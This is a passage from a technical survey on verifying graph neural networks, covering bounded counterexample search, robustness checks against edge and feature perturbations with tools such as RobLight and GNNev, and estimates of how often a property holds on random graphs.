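The prototype's trained network shows the problem in a more extreme form. In the previous section's experiments with random graphs, every target property requires at least eight nodes. A check of graphs with up to two nodes can therefore find nodes that the network wrongly accepts, but it cannot test whether the network recognises the property.

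Sometimes a bounded check settles the whole claim. One case is the claim that having at least k blue neighbours, with k at most 3, is necessary or sufficient for the example network to accept a node v. If v has more than three blue neighbours in a counterexample, we can remove edges until three are left without changing the network's answer or the truth of the formula. Nodes that are not neighbours of v do not matter. So if a counterexample exists, there is one with at most four nodes, and checking up to N = 4 is enough. For local truncated-ReLU networks in general, the known bound on the size of the smallest counterexample is exponential, which is far too large for such a search.

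If the network is local, a proof under a degree limit covers graphs of every size, so it leaves fewer graphs unchecked than a proof under a size limit. In most drug molecules, no atom has bonds to more than four others, so a proof for graphs of degree at most four covers these molecules however many atoms they have. Social networks have no such natural limit, since one account can have millions of followers.

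For local networks, checking all graphs up to a large enough size also proves the claim for all graphs within a degree limit. With two layers and a degree limit of three, the largest tree has ten nodes. If no graph with up to ten nodes violates the claim, then no graph of degree at most three does, provided the specification also depends only on nodes within two edges of v.

### Counterexamples that could not occur

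A solver may return a graph that could never occur in the application, such as a molecule in which one atom is both carbon and hydrogen, or one in which a carbon atom has nine bonds. Such a graph refutes the claim about all graphs, but it may be irrelevant to the network's users. They can exclude it by adding a precondition χ that describes the graphs they care about. The test formula for sufficiency then becomes χ ∧ φ ∧ ¬A.

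A precondition can rule out one counterexample but leave others. The claim in the fourth section was that the two-layer network accepts every node with at least two neighbours that each have at least two blue neighbours. Each row of the table adds a precondition to those above it.

| Precondition | Smallest counterexample |
|---|---|
| none | 2 nodes |
| No node is both red and blue | 3 nodes |
| No node has an edge to itself | 4 nodes |
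| The graph is a tree | 7 nodes |

In the second row, the counterexample has a red node r and two blue nodes, b and c. Node r has edges to itself, b and c, and node b has edges to itself and c. Both r and b have two blue neighbours, but the first layer accepts only b, so the second layer rejects r. With the first precondition and graphs limited to two nodes, a solver would report no violation, even though the claim is false.

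The preconditions we can use depend on the method. Sälzer and Lange's procedure allows a degree limit together with lists of linear inequalities for the labels of nodes near v. Such a list cannot restrict a label to just the two values 0 and 1, because if it allows both, it also allows every value in between. In the example with two neighbours, the solver could therefore return r = 0.7. We can avoid this by running the solver once with r = 0 and once with r = 1, but the number of runs doubles with each further label.

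A size-limited search allows more kinds of preconditions. The problem stays in NP with any precondition that can be checked in polynomial time, because an algorithm can guess the graph and then check the precondition. For instance, we could require the graph to be connected, which no first-order formula can express. In the prototype, such a condition would take a few more lines of C, which would also make the solver's formula longer.

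Preconditions can also be too strict. If no graph within the limit satisfies both χ and φ, the sufficiency claim holds trivially. For example, no graph with at most seven nodes contains a node with the prototype's target property, so a check up to that size would trivially confirm that the trained network accepts every such node. The satisfiability test from the second section also detects this problem when applied to χ ∧ φ instead of φ.

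A specification can rarely capture everything that makes a graph realistic. For example, a molecule can have the right number of bonds at every atom and still be too unstable to exist. An alternative is to start from a real graph and allow only small changes to it. Sälzer and Lange point out that a fixed number of changes also limits the degree, so their procedure covers this case for node classifiers.

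## How are trained networks checked around one given graph?

Most tools for verifying trained GNNs start from one real graph, such as a citation network or a molecule, and look for a small change to it that would alter the network's answer. Because all the nodes and most of the edges are known, the problem is decidable even for ReLU networks whose satisfiability on all graphs is undecidable. The tools can often solve it in seconds for networks with three or four layers.

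### Fragile edges and budgets

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, describe the permitted changes with three settings:

- The fragile edges are the pairs of nodes where an attacker may delete an existing edge or add a missing one.
- The global budget is the largest number of changes in the whole graph.
- The per-node budget is the largest number of changes to any one node's set of neighbours.

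A network is robust at a node v if it gives v the same class on every graph within these limits. A permitted graph on which v gets a different class is an attack. Lu and colleagues keep the nodes' labels fixed, while *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also lets each label vary within a given range. In both papers, each node's update uses the nodes that point to it, so the networks are the outgoing-only networks of the earlier sections with all arrows reversed.

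In the second graph from the first section, a has edges to b, c and d, and c has edges to b and d. If no node can have an edge to itself, the number of permitted graphs, including the original, is as follows.

| Fragile edges | Global budget | Per-node budget | Permitted graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 5 existing edges | 1 | none | 6 |
| the 5 existing edges | 2 | none | 16 |
| the 5 existing edges | 2 | 1 | 12 |
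| the 5 existing edges | 5 | none | 32 |
| all 12 pairs | 1 | none | 13 |
| all 12 pairs | 2 | none | 79 |
| all 12 pairs | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| all 12 pairs | 12 | none | 4,096 |

The example network accepts both a and c in this graph. It is not robust at a, which is red and needs all three of its blue neighbours, so an attack takes only one deletion. An attack at c takes two deletions, because c is not red and has two blue neighbours. The network is therefore robust at c with a per-node budget of 1, whatever the global budget.

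An undirected graph of 18 atoms has 153 pairs of nodes, so a global budget of five edge changes allows about 677 million graphs.

When there are more than two classes, the network gives v the class with the highest score. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the worst-case margin between the predicted class and a rival as the smallest value, over all permitted graphs, of the predicted class's score minus the rival's. If the margin is positive for every rival, the network is robust. Their tool tests only one rival per node, which is easier but gives a weaker guarantee. Lu and colleagues count a tie as robust, while Liu and colleagues count it as a violation.

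### Finding an attack and proving there is none

Lu and colleagues call the robustness problem NP-complete in their main text but prove in the appendix that it is coNP-complete. NP-completeness fits the problem of deciding whether an attack exists, while coNP-completeness fits the problem of deciding whether there is none.

Their hardness proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers from a list add up to a target. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 6 and 9, and the target is 11. We give a node v five neighbours with the labels 3, 5, 6, 9 and −11. A two-layer ReLU network adds up these labels and gives v one class if the total is 0 and another otherwise. The total is 12 at first. The attacker may delete up to four of the five edges. Deleting the edges to 3 and 9 leaves 5 + 6 − 11 = 0, which changes the class. In general, an attack exists exactly when some of the numbers add up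 to the target.

For sums and means, the same small network works for every list, so the problem is hard even if the network never changes. But the budget has to grow with the list, because for any fixed budget the number of permitted graphs is polynomial in the number of fragile edges. With a budget of one, for example, we can run the network once per fragile edge.

### Fixed edges and varying features

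When the graph is fixed and only its labels can change, the GNN unrolls into an ordinary feedforward network, as it did for each tree shape in the previous section. Wu and colleagues used this unrolling in 2022 to check the job scheduler Decima. For a given set of jobs, the unrolled network has 140 layers. The median number of activations is about 5,800 for sets of five jobs and 11,000 for sets of ten.

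A common way to verify a feedforward network is to compute bounds for each layer from the bounds of the layer before. Each step can make the bounds looser than necessary, and this looseness accumulates over 140 layers. Wu and colleagues therefore also work backwards. They assume that the output violates the property and use linear programming to find which values in earlier layers this would require. In their toy example, a violation would require one value to be at most −1.5, but the forward bounds place it between −0.1 and 1, so there is no violation. If the two sets of bounds don't contradict each other, their tool, vegas, repeats both passes with the tighter bounds. If that doesn't settle the question, it sends the problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

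Vegas can also check several rival nodes at once, because Decima scores every node with the same function. For example, if the same vector entry has the ranges [−2, 2], [−1, 3] and [3, 5] in three rival nodes, vegas first checks a single imaginary rival with the range [−2, 5]. If the preferred node scores higher than this rival, it scores higher than all three. If not, vegas removes one node from the group, here the one with the range [3, 5], and checks it separately.

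Wu and colleagues tested whether a user could get a job scheduled next by overstating its number of tasks and total duration by up to 20 times. They chose 298 situations that were likely to be hard, in which the two leading jobs had similar scores, and allowed an hour and 32 threads for each. Forward bounds followed by Gurobi settled 233 of them, and adding the backward passes raised this to 275. They also checked 30 cases over five consecutive scheduling decisions. In 22, they proved that the user could not get the job scheduled earlier, and in the other eight they found a successful misstatement.

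### Bounds when edges are uncertain

If edges can change, a node's sum no longer has fixed terms, but we can still compute bounds for it. Liu and colleagues give an example of a node with these possible neighbours:

- one certain neighbour, with a value between 0 and 1
- two neighbours whose edges the attacker may delete, with values in [2, 3] and [3, 5]
- two other nodes to which the attacker may add edges, with values in [−3, 4] and [−2, 2]

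The table assumes that the attacker may make one change. It compares the tightest possible bounds with those from a simple rule that ignores this budget. The paper gives the figures for the maximum and the mean, and those for the sum can be derived in the same way.

| Aggregation | Ignoring the budget | With a budget of one |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −5 to 15 | 2 to 13 |
| Maximum | −3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
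| Mean | −1.67 to 3.33 | 0.5 to 3.25 |

For example, the sum can be as low as 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 if no edges change. Deleting the edge to the neighbour with value 3 lowers it to 2, and so does adding an edge to the node with value −3. The simple rule assumes that the attacker can delete both fragile edges and add both missing ones.

### Edges as unknowns in a mixed-integer program

Bounds alone often can't settle whether an attack exists. Hojny and colleagues therefore turn the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each fragile edge gets an unknown A, which is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent. If x is the value at the other end of the edge, the edge contributes z = A × x to the sum. This product is not linear, but if x lies between ℓ and h, four linear constraints have the same effect:

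$$\ell A \le z \le hA, \qquad x - h(1-A) \le z \le x - \ell(1-A)$$

The first two constraints force z to be 0 when A = 0, and the last two force z to equal x when A = 1. Another 0/1 unknown for each ReLU determines whether it outputs 0 or its input. The solver then looks for the smallest margin the budgets allow.

Such solvers first let A take fractional values, because the relaxed problem is much easier. Its solution gives a lower bound on the margin, and if that bound is positive, no attack exists. Otherwise the solver picks an edge, splits the problem into one case where the edge is present and one where it is absent, and repeats the process on each until every case is settled.

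Tight bounds make the relaxed problem more informative. Suppose the attacker wants to add an edge to a node with value x = 1. If the known bounds on x are 0 and 10, the constraints allow z = 1 with A = 0.1, so the attacker gets the full effect of the edge by adding only a tenth of it. If the bounds are 0 and 1, A = 0.1 allows at most z = 0.1.

Hojny and colleagues' tool, which later papers call SCIP-MPNN, extends the open-source solver SCIP. It uses the budgets to tighten the bounds, and one version tightens them again each time the search fixes an edge. With this tightening, SCIP solved 266 more graph-classification problems than before. For large graphs, they allow only deletions, so that only nodes within L edges of v matter, where L is the number of layers.

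### Solving one layer at a time

The number of relevant nodes can grow rapidly with each layer, so encoding the whole network at once can produce a very large program. The tool of Liu and colleagues, GNNev, adds the layers one at a time, starting from the last:

1. It computes bounds for the values at every layer.
2. It gives Gurobi the constraints of the last layer only, with the bounds as limits on that layer's inputs, and asks for a violation.
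3. If no violation exists, the network is robust. Adding more constraints could only remove solutions.
4. If a violation exists, it may use inputs that the earlier layers can't produce, so GNNev adds the constraints of the layer before and asks again.
5. If there is still a violation once all the layers are in, it is a real attack.

The two-layer network from the third section accepts v if the first layer accepts at least two of v's neighbours. If the attacker can delete only one edge, and the bounds show that the first layer accepts three of v's neighbours whatever the attacker does, then at least two accepted neighbours remain. GNNev can then stop after step 3 without encoding the first layer.

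GNNev was the first exact verifier for networks that aggregate by maximum or mean. An exact verifier reaches a definite verdict given enough time, although solvers such as Gurobi still use rounded arithmetic. On 2,708 nodes from Cora, a citation network of papers, layer-by-layer solving reduced the average time for sum networks from 9.2 to 7.8 seconds. The reduction was larger for nodes where the network was robust, with the average falling from 6.5 to 5.0 seconds.

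Liu and colleagues tested three-layer sum networks with a limit of 300 seconds per check, allowing only deletions. GNNev solved all the Cora checks for every budget from 1 to 50, taking 5 to 8 seconds on average, compared with about 14 seconds for SCIP-MPNN. For ENZYMES, a dataset of 600 small protein graphs, the number it solved first fell and then rose as the budget grew:

| Global budget | Solved | Proved robust |
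|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 582 |
| 2 | 495 | 399 |
| 5 | 152 | 43 |
| 10 | 210 | 9 |
| 50 | 544 | 2 |

The middle budgets are the hardest for GNNev. A budget of one leaves few graphs to search, and a budget of 50 lets the attacker delete so many edges that attacks are easy to find.

They also looked for attacks that change a single label. One of their networks, which aggregates by mean, detects fraudulent users in data from Amazon. Changing only the length of the username, within a range of 1 to 10, changed the network's answer for 29.1% of the nodes they tested. Users can easily change their usernames, so this attack is more realistic than many changes to edges.

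### A search guided by quick tests

Lu and colleagues' tool, RobLight, does not use a general solver. It keeps a graph in which some edges are undecided and applies two quick tests to it:

1. It gives every undecided edge its original status and runs the network on the resulting graph. If the class of v has changed, this graph is an attack, and the answer is SAT.
2. It computes bounds for the scores at v that hold however the undecided edges turn out. If the lower bound for the predicted class is at least the upper bound for every other class, no attack is possible, and the answer is UNSAT. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

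If neither test succeeds, the answer is UNKNOWN. RobLight then picks an undecided edge and tries first changing it, which uses one unit of the budget, and then leaving it unchanged. Both tests take polynomial time, but the number of graphs to test can be exponential in the number of fragile edges.

In the second graph, suppose the edges from c to b and from c to d are fragile. Both b and d are blue, and the example network accepts c if c has at least one blue neighbour. The table shows the search for budgets of one and two.

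| Budget | Decisions so far | Changes left | Blue neighbours in test 1 | Range in test 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 2 | 0 to 2 | UNKNOWN |
| 1 | delete the edge to b | 0 | 1 | 1 | UNSAT |
| 1 | keep the edge to b | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 | UNSAT |
| 2 | none | 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | UNKNOWN |
| 2 | delete the edge to b | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | UNKNOWN |
| 2 | delete both edges | 0 | 0 | 0 | SAT |

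With a budget of one, both branches end in UNSAT, so the network is robust at c. With a budget of two, the search finds an attack and stops without trying the other branches. If test 2 accounted for the budget, it would give the range 1 to 2 in the first row and settle the first search immediately.

RobLight also saves time by recomputing only the values that a changed edge can affect. It decides the edges closest to v first, because they influence more of the calculation. It also multiplies the neighbours' values by the weights before adding them up. Suppose a network computes #red − #blue, and one undecided edge leads to a node that is both red and blue. If we bound the two counts separately, this neighbour adds 0 or 1 to each, so the bounds allow it to change the difference by anything from −1 to 1. If we subtract first, its contribution is 1 − 1 = 0 whether or not the edge exists. This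 reordering works for sums and means but not for maxima.

Together, these measures cut the average time on Cora with sum aggregation from 5.1 to 0.002 seconds on problems that all versions of the tool could solve. Using the budget in the bounds made almost no difference to RobLight, perhaps because the search already keeps track of the budget.

### How much the tools can solve

Lu and colleagues compared the three tools on four-layer networks with 32 entries per node in the hidden layers. They used two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer, and three smaller graphs of university web pages. Each row of the table covers 26,548 checks, one for every node at each budget (1, 2, 5 and 10). The checks allowed only deletions, with a time limit of 300 seconds.

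| Aggregation | Rival classes | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | one | 99.8% | 81.8% | 90.5% |
| Sum | all | 99.9% | 85.4% | – |
| Maximum | all | 99.7% | 74.7% | – |
| Mean | all | 99.9% | 79.6% | – |

For sum networks and all rival classes, RobLight's average time on the checks it solved was at most 0.3 seconds on each dataset, while GNNev's was between 10 and 23 seconds. Part of this gap comes from the small budgets, because a budget of one or two leaves RobLight few graphs to try. It solved every check with those budgets, in about 0.01 seconds on average. But RobLight also did much better than GNNev with a budget of ten. On Cora, it solved 2,702 of 2,708 checks with that budget, while GNNev solved 2,000.

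SCIP-MPNN solved more of these checks than GNNev, although it was slower in Liu and colleagues' three-layer tests. Liu and colleagues ran it with Gurobi in their comparison, while Lu and colleagues used SCIP in theirs because the Gurobi version has a bug that can make it report that a solvable problem has no solution.

Networks that classify whole graphs are harder to check, because a change anywhere can affect the answer. Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks on ENZYMES and on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules. They allowed up to five changes, including both additions and deletions, and set a time limit of 600 seconds. For sum networks and one rival class, RobLight solved all 1,128 checks on MUTAG and 94% of the 3,600 on ENZYMES, while SCIP-MPNN solved 42% and 19%, respectively. Only 58 of the MUTAG checks ended in a proof of robustness, so in most cases a few changes to the molecule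 could change the answer.

RobLight can also compute a node's robustness radius, the largest budget for which the network is still robust at that node. For the sum network on Cora, one deletion could change the class of 580 of the 2,708 nodes, while no number of deletions could change the class of 1,447 others. The largest finite radius was 7, and 17 checks ran out of time.

Lu and colleagues know of no tool that reports exact results for changing edges beyond four layers with 32 entries each.

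### Why robust and non-robust cases differ

The next table gives average times in seconds for sum networks with a budget of ten. It covers only nodes where checking against one rival class and checking against all rival classes give the same result.

| Dataset | RobLight, robust | RobLight, not robust | GNNev, robust | GNNev, not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.02 | 0.06 | 10.44 | 25.01 |
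| CiteSeer | 0.38 | 0.01 | 12.90 | 26.55 |
| Cornell | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.62 | 11.17 |
| Texas | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 19.19 |
| Wisconsin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 8.80 | 30.47 |

RobLight is faster when an attack exists. It runs the network on an actual graph at every step, so it often finds an attack early and can stop. To prove robustness, it has to rule out every branch.

GNNev is faster when the network is robust, because the last one or two layers may be enough to rule out a violation. If an attack exists, every partial version of the problem has a solution too, so GNNev can't stop until it has added all the layers.

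One could therefore run both kinds of tool in parallel, but this would rarely help on these datasets because RobLight is so much faster. GNNev is still useful for changes to labels, which RobLight does not support. Liu and colleagues also point out that mixed-integer methods allow certificates that a separate program can check, whereas RobLight produces none. A record of RobLight's search could probably serve as a certificate, since another program could recompute the bounds that ruled out each branch, but it might be very long.

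### Certificates that may be inconclusive

Incomplete methods compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin without the search. If the bound is positive, the network is robust. If it is negative, there may be an attack, or the bound may just be too loose. RobLight's second test is an incomplete method, and the search around it makes the tool complete.

Most of the earlier methods for GNNs are incomplete, and each covers only certain changes. Hojny and colleagues list one that covers only feature changes, others that cover only edge changes, and one that covers only deletions.

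Set-based methods can represent uncertain features and uncertain edges together. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, take this approach. Liu and colleagues classify their method as approximate and based on zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of vectors of the form

$$c + e_1 g_1 + \ldots + e_k g_k, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1$$

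where c and the g's are fixed vectors. Each e stands for one source of uncertainty, so a zonotope can record that two values depend on the same unknown. Suppose a label x lies between 0 and 1 and reaches a node along two paths, one with weight 1 and one with weight −1. Separate bounds for the two paths give a total between −1 and 1. If we write x as ½ + ½e, the two terms cancel and the total is exactly 0. An activation function such as ReLU generally turns a zonotope into a set of another shape, so the method has to enclose that set in a new zonotope, which can make the result inconclusive.

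Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes the most common answer. Its guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to a single run of the original network, and holds only with high probability, so Liu and colleagues don't compare it directly with exact methods.

Wu and colleagues' results show how much a complete search can add. They repeated their scheduling checks without Gurobi and with a smaller range of misstatements, up to eight times the true values. Forward bounds alone settled none of the 298 checks, and forward and backward bounds together settled 119. The version with Gurobi settled 275, even though its larger range of misstatements made the checks harder.

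An exact tool with a time limit can also fail to give an answer, as GNNev did for a quarter of the checks on four-layer networks with max aggregation. Incomplete methods have more predictable running times, so a sensible approach for large graphs is to run one first and then use an exact tool on the cases that remain open.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate for one node does not apply to other nodes, even in the same graph. In the second graph, the example network is robust at c against one deletion, but not at a. Even certificates for every paper in Cora do not cover a paper that someone adds later.

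However, if a network is local and outgoing-only, and the attacker can only delete edges, the same certificate also holds in other graphs. The part that v can reach in at most L steps must look the same, but the rest of the graph can be any size. This fails if the attacker can add edges to nodes outside that part.

The verdict also depends on which edges are treated as fragile. To test added edges, Liu and colleagues chose one random missing edge per node for node classification and three for graph classification. GNNev's verdict is exact for those edges, but an attacker could add a different one. Neither GNNev nor RobLight covers added nodes, so a certificate for a social network does not apply to an attacker who creates fake accounts.

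A robust answer can be wrong. A network that accepts every node of every graph is perfectly robust. The three-layer networks that Liu and colleagues trained on CiteSeer had an accuracy of about 72%, so some of their robust answers may well be wrong. Changing a graph can also change the correct class. For example, removing a bond from a toxic molecule may produce a harmless one, and a network that still classifies the molecule as toxic would be robust but wrong.

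A property such as strategy-proofness describes the desired behaviour more directly than robustness does. Wu and colleagues explain that their tool could in principle prove strategy-proofness for all sets of jobs with fewer than N stages by checking each possible graph structure separately. Each check would cover a range of features but would need two copies of the network, one for the true features and one for the misstated ones. Ten stages already allow more than a trillion structures, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a practical method would have to reason about many structures at once.

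## Can one measure the share of graphs on which a property holds?

A single counterexample makes a claim invalid, even if the claim is true on almost every graph. For trained networks, invalidity is often predictable, because training rarely produces an exact copy of a short rule. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extracted logical rules to imitate trained graph classifiers. The rules gave the same answer as the networks on about 60% to 87% of test graphs, depending on the dataset, with the classes weighted equally. An equivalence check would fail for all of these rules, so it would not distinguish the best from the worst.

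*On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting* (Ghosh and Schwarzentruber, 2026) studies the share of graphs on which a formula is true.

### The share of n-node graphs

For a formula φ in K#, the counting logic from the third section, let μₙ(φ) be the fraction of pointed graphs with n nodes where φ is true. The nodes are numbered 1 to n, and node 1 is the chosen node. Edges are directed, and a node may have an edge to itself. With k labels there are 2^(n² + kn) such graphs, and we can draw one uniformly at random by tossing a fair coin for each possible edge and for each label at each node.

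The claim that the example network accepts every node with at least two blue neighbours can be checked on graphs with two nodes and the labels red and blue. There are 2^8 = 256 such graphs. The chosen node v has two blue neighbours if it has edges to itself and to the other node, and both nodes are blue. This fixes four of the eight coin tosses, which leaves 16 graphs. The network rejects v in the eight of these where v is also red, so the claim is true on 248 of the 256 graphs, or 96.9%.

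That figure overstates the network's performance, because the claim is trivially true wherever v has fewer than two blue neighbours. The network accepts v in only half of the 16 graphs that meet the condition. For a fixed n, this conditional share is the ratio of two counts. Ghosh and Schwarzentruber list computing conditional shares as an open problem. The limit for large graphs is probably harder, because both counts can shrink towards zero as a fraction of all graphs.

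### Counting is at least as hard as finding one

One can decide both satisfiability and validity for graphs of size n from an exact count of those that satisfy φ. At that size, φ is unsatisfiable if the count is 0 and valid if the count equals the total number of graphs. Counting is therefore at least as hard as deciding either question.

It can also be much harder. For example, a propositional formula can be an "or" of several lists of conditions, such as (p and not q) or (q and r). Finding a solution is easy, since we only need one list without a contradiction. But counting the solutions is as hard as counting those of any propositional formula, because the lists can overlap.

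#P is the class of problems that count the successful guesses of a non-deterministic polynomial-time algorithm. #PSPACE and #EXPTIME are the corresponding classes for polynomial memory and exponential time. The table combines Ghosh and Schwarzentruber's results with some direct consequences. In the trees, every node above the last level has exactly n children, and the depth equals the nesting depth of the formula.

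| Structures | How n is written | Counting | Is there at least one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with n children per node | unary or binary | in #PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Graphs with n nodes | unary | #P-complete | NP-complete |
| Graphs with n nodes | binary | in #EXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

When the number of nodes n is given in unary, counting the graphs that have the property is in #P, because each successful guess of the guess-and-check algorithm in the seventh section is a different graph. The problem is #P-hard even for n = 1, because a propositional formula can be encoded in one node's labels, as before. The number of graphs is then twice the number of the formula's satisfying assignments, since the node may or may not have an edge to itself.

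For trees, counting takes at most polynomial memory, not including the space for the answer, which can be very long. With one label, two children per node and depth 40, half the number of trees, written in binary, is a 1 followed by 2,199,023,255,550 zeros. Ghosh and Schwarzentruber allow thresholds to be compressed by giving the length of each run of identical digits, and show that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether the count reaches such a threshold.

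### Estimating the share by sampling

We can estimate μₙ(φ) without exact counting by drawing N graphs at random and taking the fraction on which φ is true. Ghosh and Schwarzentruber mention an implementation of this Monte Carlo method but report no results from it.

Hoeffding's inequality tells us how many samples are enough. The probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²), so to keep it below δ we need

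$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

| Error below | Confidence | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the graphs. There are 2^10,200 graphs with 100 nodes and two labels, but 18,445 samples are still enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point.

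This doesn't contradict the hardness of counting, because the error is absolute. Sampling can't reliably distinguish a share of exactly 0 from a very small one, and telling them apart is the satisfiability problem. If all 18,445 samples satisfy a claim, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 6,000 graphs, but not that it never fails. The claim that two blue neighbours suffice for the example network fails on about 1 in 11 billion uniformly random graphs with 100 nodes, so a sampler would need billions of graphs to have a good chance of finding a violation.

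Estimating a property's share among only the graphs that meet a condition takes more samples. If one graph in a thousand meets the condition, we have to draw about 18 million graphs to get 18,445 that do.

### Zero-one laws

If all graphs of a given size are weighted equally, the share that satisfies a first-order statement about the whole graph tends to 0 or 1 as the size grows. For example, almost every large graph contains a triangle. Glebskii and colleagues published this zero-one law in 1969, and Ronald Fagin published a proof in 1976. Statements about a chosen node can have other limits. For example, "v is red" is true on half of the graphs of every size.

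In *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks*, Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan (2023) proved similar laws for graph classifiers on undirected random graphs with a fixed edge probability and independent random labels. If a network averages over neighbours, each node averages over more values as the graph grows, so the results at all nodes approach the same vector in each layer. If the network also averages over all nodes at the end, its answer on large graphs depends only on which side of the threshold the limit falls. The law can fail if the limit is exactly on the threshold.

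Networks in which each node adds up its neighbours' vectors reach the same outcome in another way. The weighted sums grow with the graph until an activation function with an upper and a lower limit, such as truncated ReLU, gives every node one of its two extreme values. For this to happen, the weighted sums must not cancel out on average. The published condition also requires a non-zero sum even when all the inputs are 0, which excludes truncated ReLU in networks with two or more layers. This exclusion seems to be a technicality, since a layer that outputs 0 everywhere still treats all nodes alike.

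In experiments with random weights and one to three layers, the averaging networks converged to one answer once the graphs had about 1,000 nodes. The summing networks converged more slowly, and Adam-Day and colleagues tested them on graphs with up to 100,000 nodes.

However, a share that seems to have converged can still change as graphs grow. On large uniform graphs, the example network accepts almost every node. The first section's modified network, which rejects nodes with more than 1,000 blue neighbours, also accepts almost every node at a graph size of 3,000. But each node has blue edges to about a quarter of the graph, so the modified network rejects about half of the chosen nodes at 4,000 nodes and almost all of them at 5,000.

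### Shares that tend to one half or never settle

The formula #p ≥ #q, meaning that v has at least as many p-neighbours as q-neighbours, does not obey a zero-one law. Its two sides are equally likely to be larger, so the share is one half plus half the probability of a tie. Ghosh and Schwarzentruber derive an exact formula, which simplifies to

$$\mu_n(\#p \geq \#q) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{n+1}} \sum_{m=0}^{n} 4^{-m} \binom{2m}{m} \binom{n}{m}$$

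where m is the number of v's neighbours. This gives 7/8 for n = 1 and 51/64 for n = 2. Ties become rarer as graphs grow, so the share falls to about 0.540 at 100 nodes and 0.504 at 10,000, and tends to 1/2. A GNN can compute this comparison with the weights 1 and −1, which cancel out on average when p and q are equally common. It is therefore one of the exceptions to the law for summing networks.

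The exception depends on p and q being equally likely. If each node has label p with probability 0.51 and q with probability 0.49, the limit is 1 instead of 1/2. Ghosh and Schwarzentruber conjecture that formulas built only from comparisons of this kind obey a zero-one law whenever the label probabilities rule out such coincidences.

Some shares have no limit at all. The following formula is about trees in which every node above the last level has n children:

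$$\#(\#\top = 2 \times \#p) \;\geq\; \#(\#\top = 2 \times \#p - 1)$$

The left side counts the root's children that have as many children with p as without. The right side counts those that have exactly one more with p than without. If n is even, the second condition is impossible, so the formula is always true. If n is odd, the first condition is impossible, so the formula is true only if none of the root's n children meets the second. The share is 1 for n = 100, about 0.00025 for n = 101, and 1 again for n = 102.

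Ghosh and Schwarzentruber also define a different limit and prove that it exists for every K# formula on trees. It is calculated from the innermost subformulas outward, replacing each one's share with its limit before moving up a level. In the example, the shares of both inner conditions tend to 0, so the method treats both counts as 0 and assigns the formula the limit 1. But the formula is almost always false for large odd n, so this limit can't be used in place of the share at a particular size.

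The oscillation depends on all nodes having the same number of children. In a uniform random graph, on average half the nodes have an even number of neighbours, whatever n is. Ghosh and Schwarzentruber leave convergence on general graphs to future work, along with whether an algorithm can decide if a formula's share converges.

### The choice of distribution

Uniform random graphs are very unlike molecules. A 20-atom molecule in which no atom has more than four bonds has at most 40 of the 190 possible bonds. Fewer than one in 10^15 of the undirected graphs on 20 nodes have so few edges. Uniform random labels also differ from those used in training. In the random graphs that Chernobrovkin and colleagues used for training, each node has exactly one of five colours. If independent fair coin tosses determined the five labels, fewer than one in 10^36 graphs with 45 nodes would meet that condition.

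The distribution can completely change the result. The next table gives the share of graphs that violate the claim that two blue neighbours suffice for the example network. In the last column, the labels are still fair coin tosses, but the edge probability is 4/n, so nodes have four neighbours on average.

| Nodes | Uniform graphs | Four neighbours on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.6% | 15.6% |
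| 20 | 3.3% | 14.3% |
| 50 | 0.004% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 0.000000009% | 13.7% |

In large uniform graphs almost every node has far more than two blue neighbours, but in the sparser graphs red nodes with exactly two such neighbours remain common at every size.

Limits also depend on the distribution. Adam-Day, Benedikt and Larrauri (2025), in *Convergence Laws for Extensions of First-Order Logic with Averaging*, summarise the limiting probabilities of first-order statements about undirected graphs. With a constant edge probability, the probability of each statement tends to 0 or 1. With edge probability c/n, it still converges, but possibly to another value. For example, when c = 1, the probability that the graph contains a triangle tends to about 15%. With edge probability n^(−α), where α is a rational number between 0 and 1, the probabilities of some statements do not converge.

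Networks that average behave more regularly, in that their class probabilities converge to constants as random graphs grow. *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues, 2024) proves this for several kinds of dense and sparse random graphs, including Barabási–Albert graphs, where new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones, as in many real networks. The result also covers networks with attention, which take weighted averages, but it does not cover networks that sum.

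In experiments, the constants for sparse graphs differed from those for dense ones. Convergence fails if the edge probability alternates between 1/2 for even n and 1/n for odd n, because the average share of isolated nodes alternates between almost 0 and about 37%. On real geographic graphs with 1,000 to 90,000 nodes, the outputs of averaging networks with random weights also became more alike, but more slowly than on random graphs.

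For a deployed network, the share on graphs like those it will receive is more useful than the share on graphs drawn uniformly at random. Hoeffding's inequality works for any distribution if the samples are independent, so we can estimate this share from real graphs not used in training. The inequality does not directly apply to many nodes from one graph, because nearby nodes share neighbours and their results are not independent. An estimate from past graphs becomes unreliable if later graphs come from a different source.

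### Rare violations and attackers

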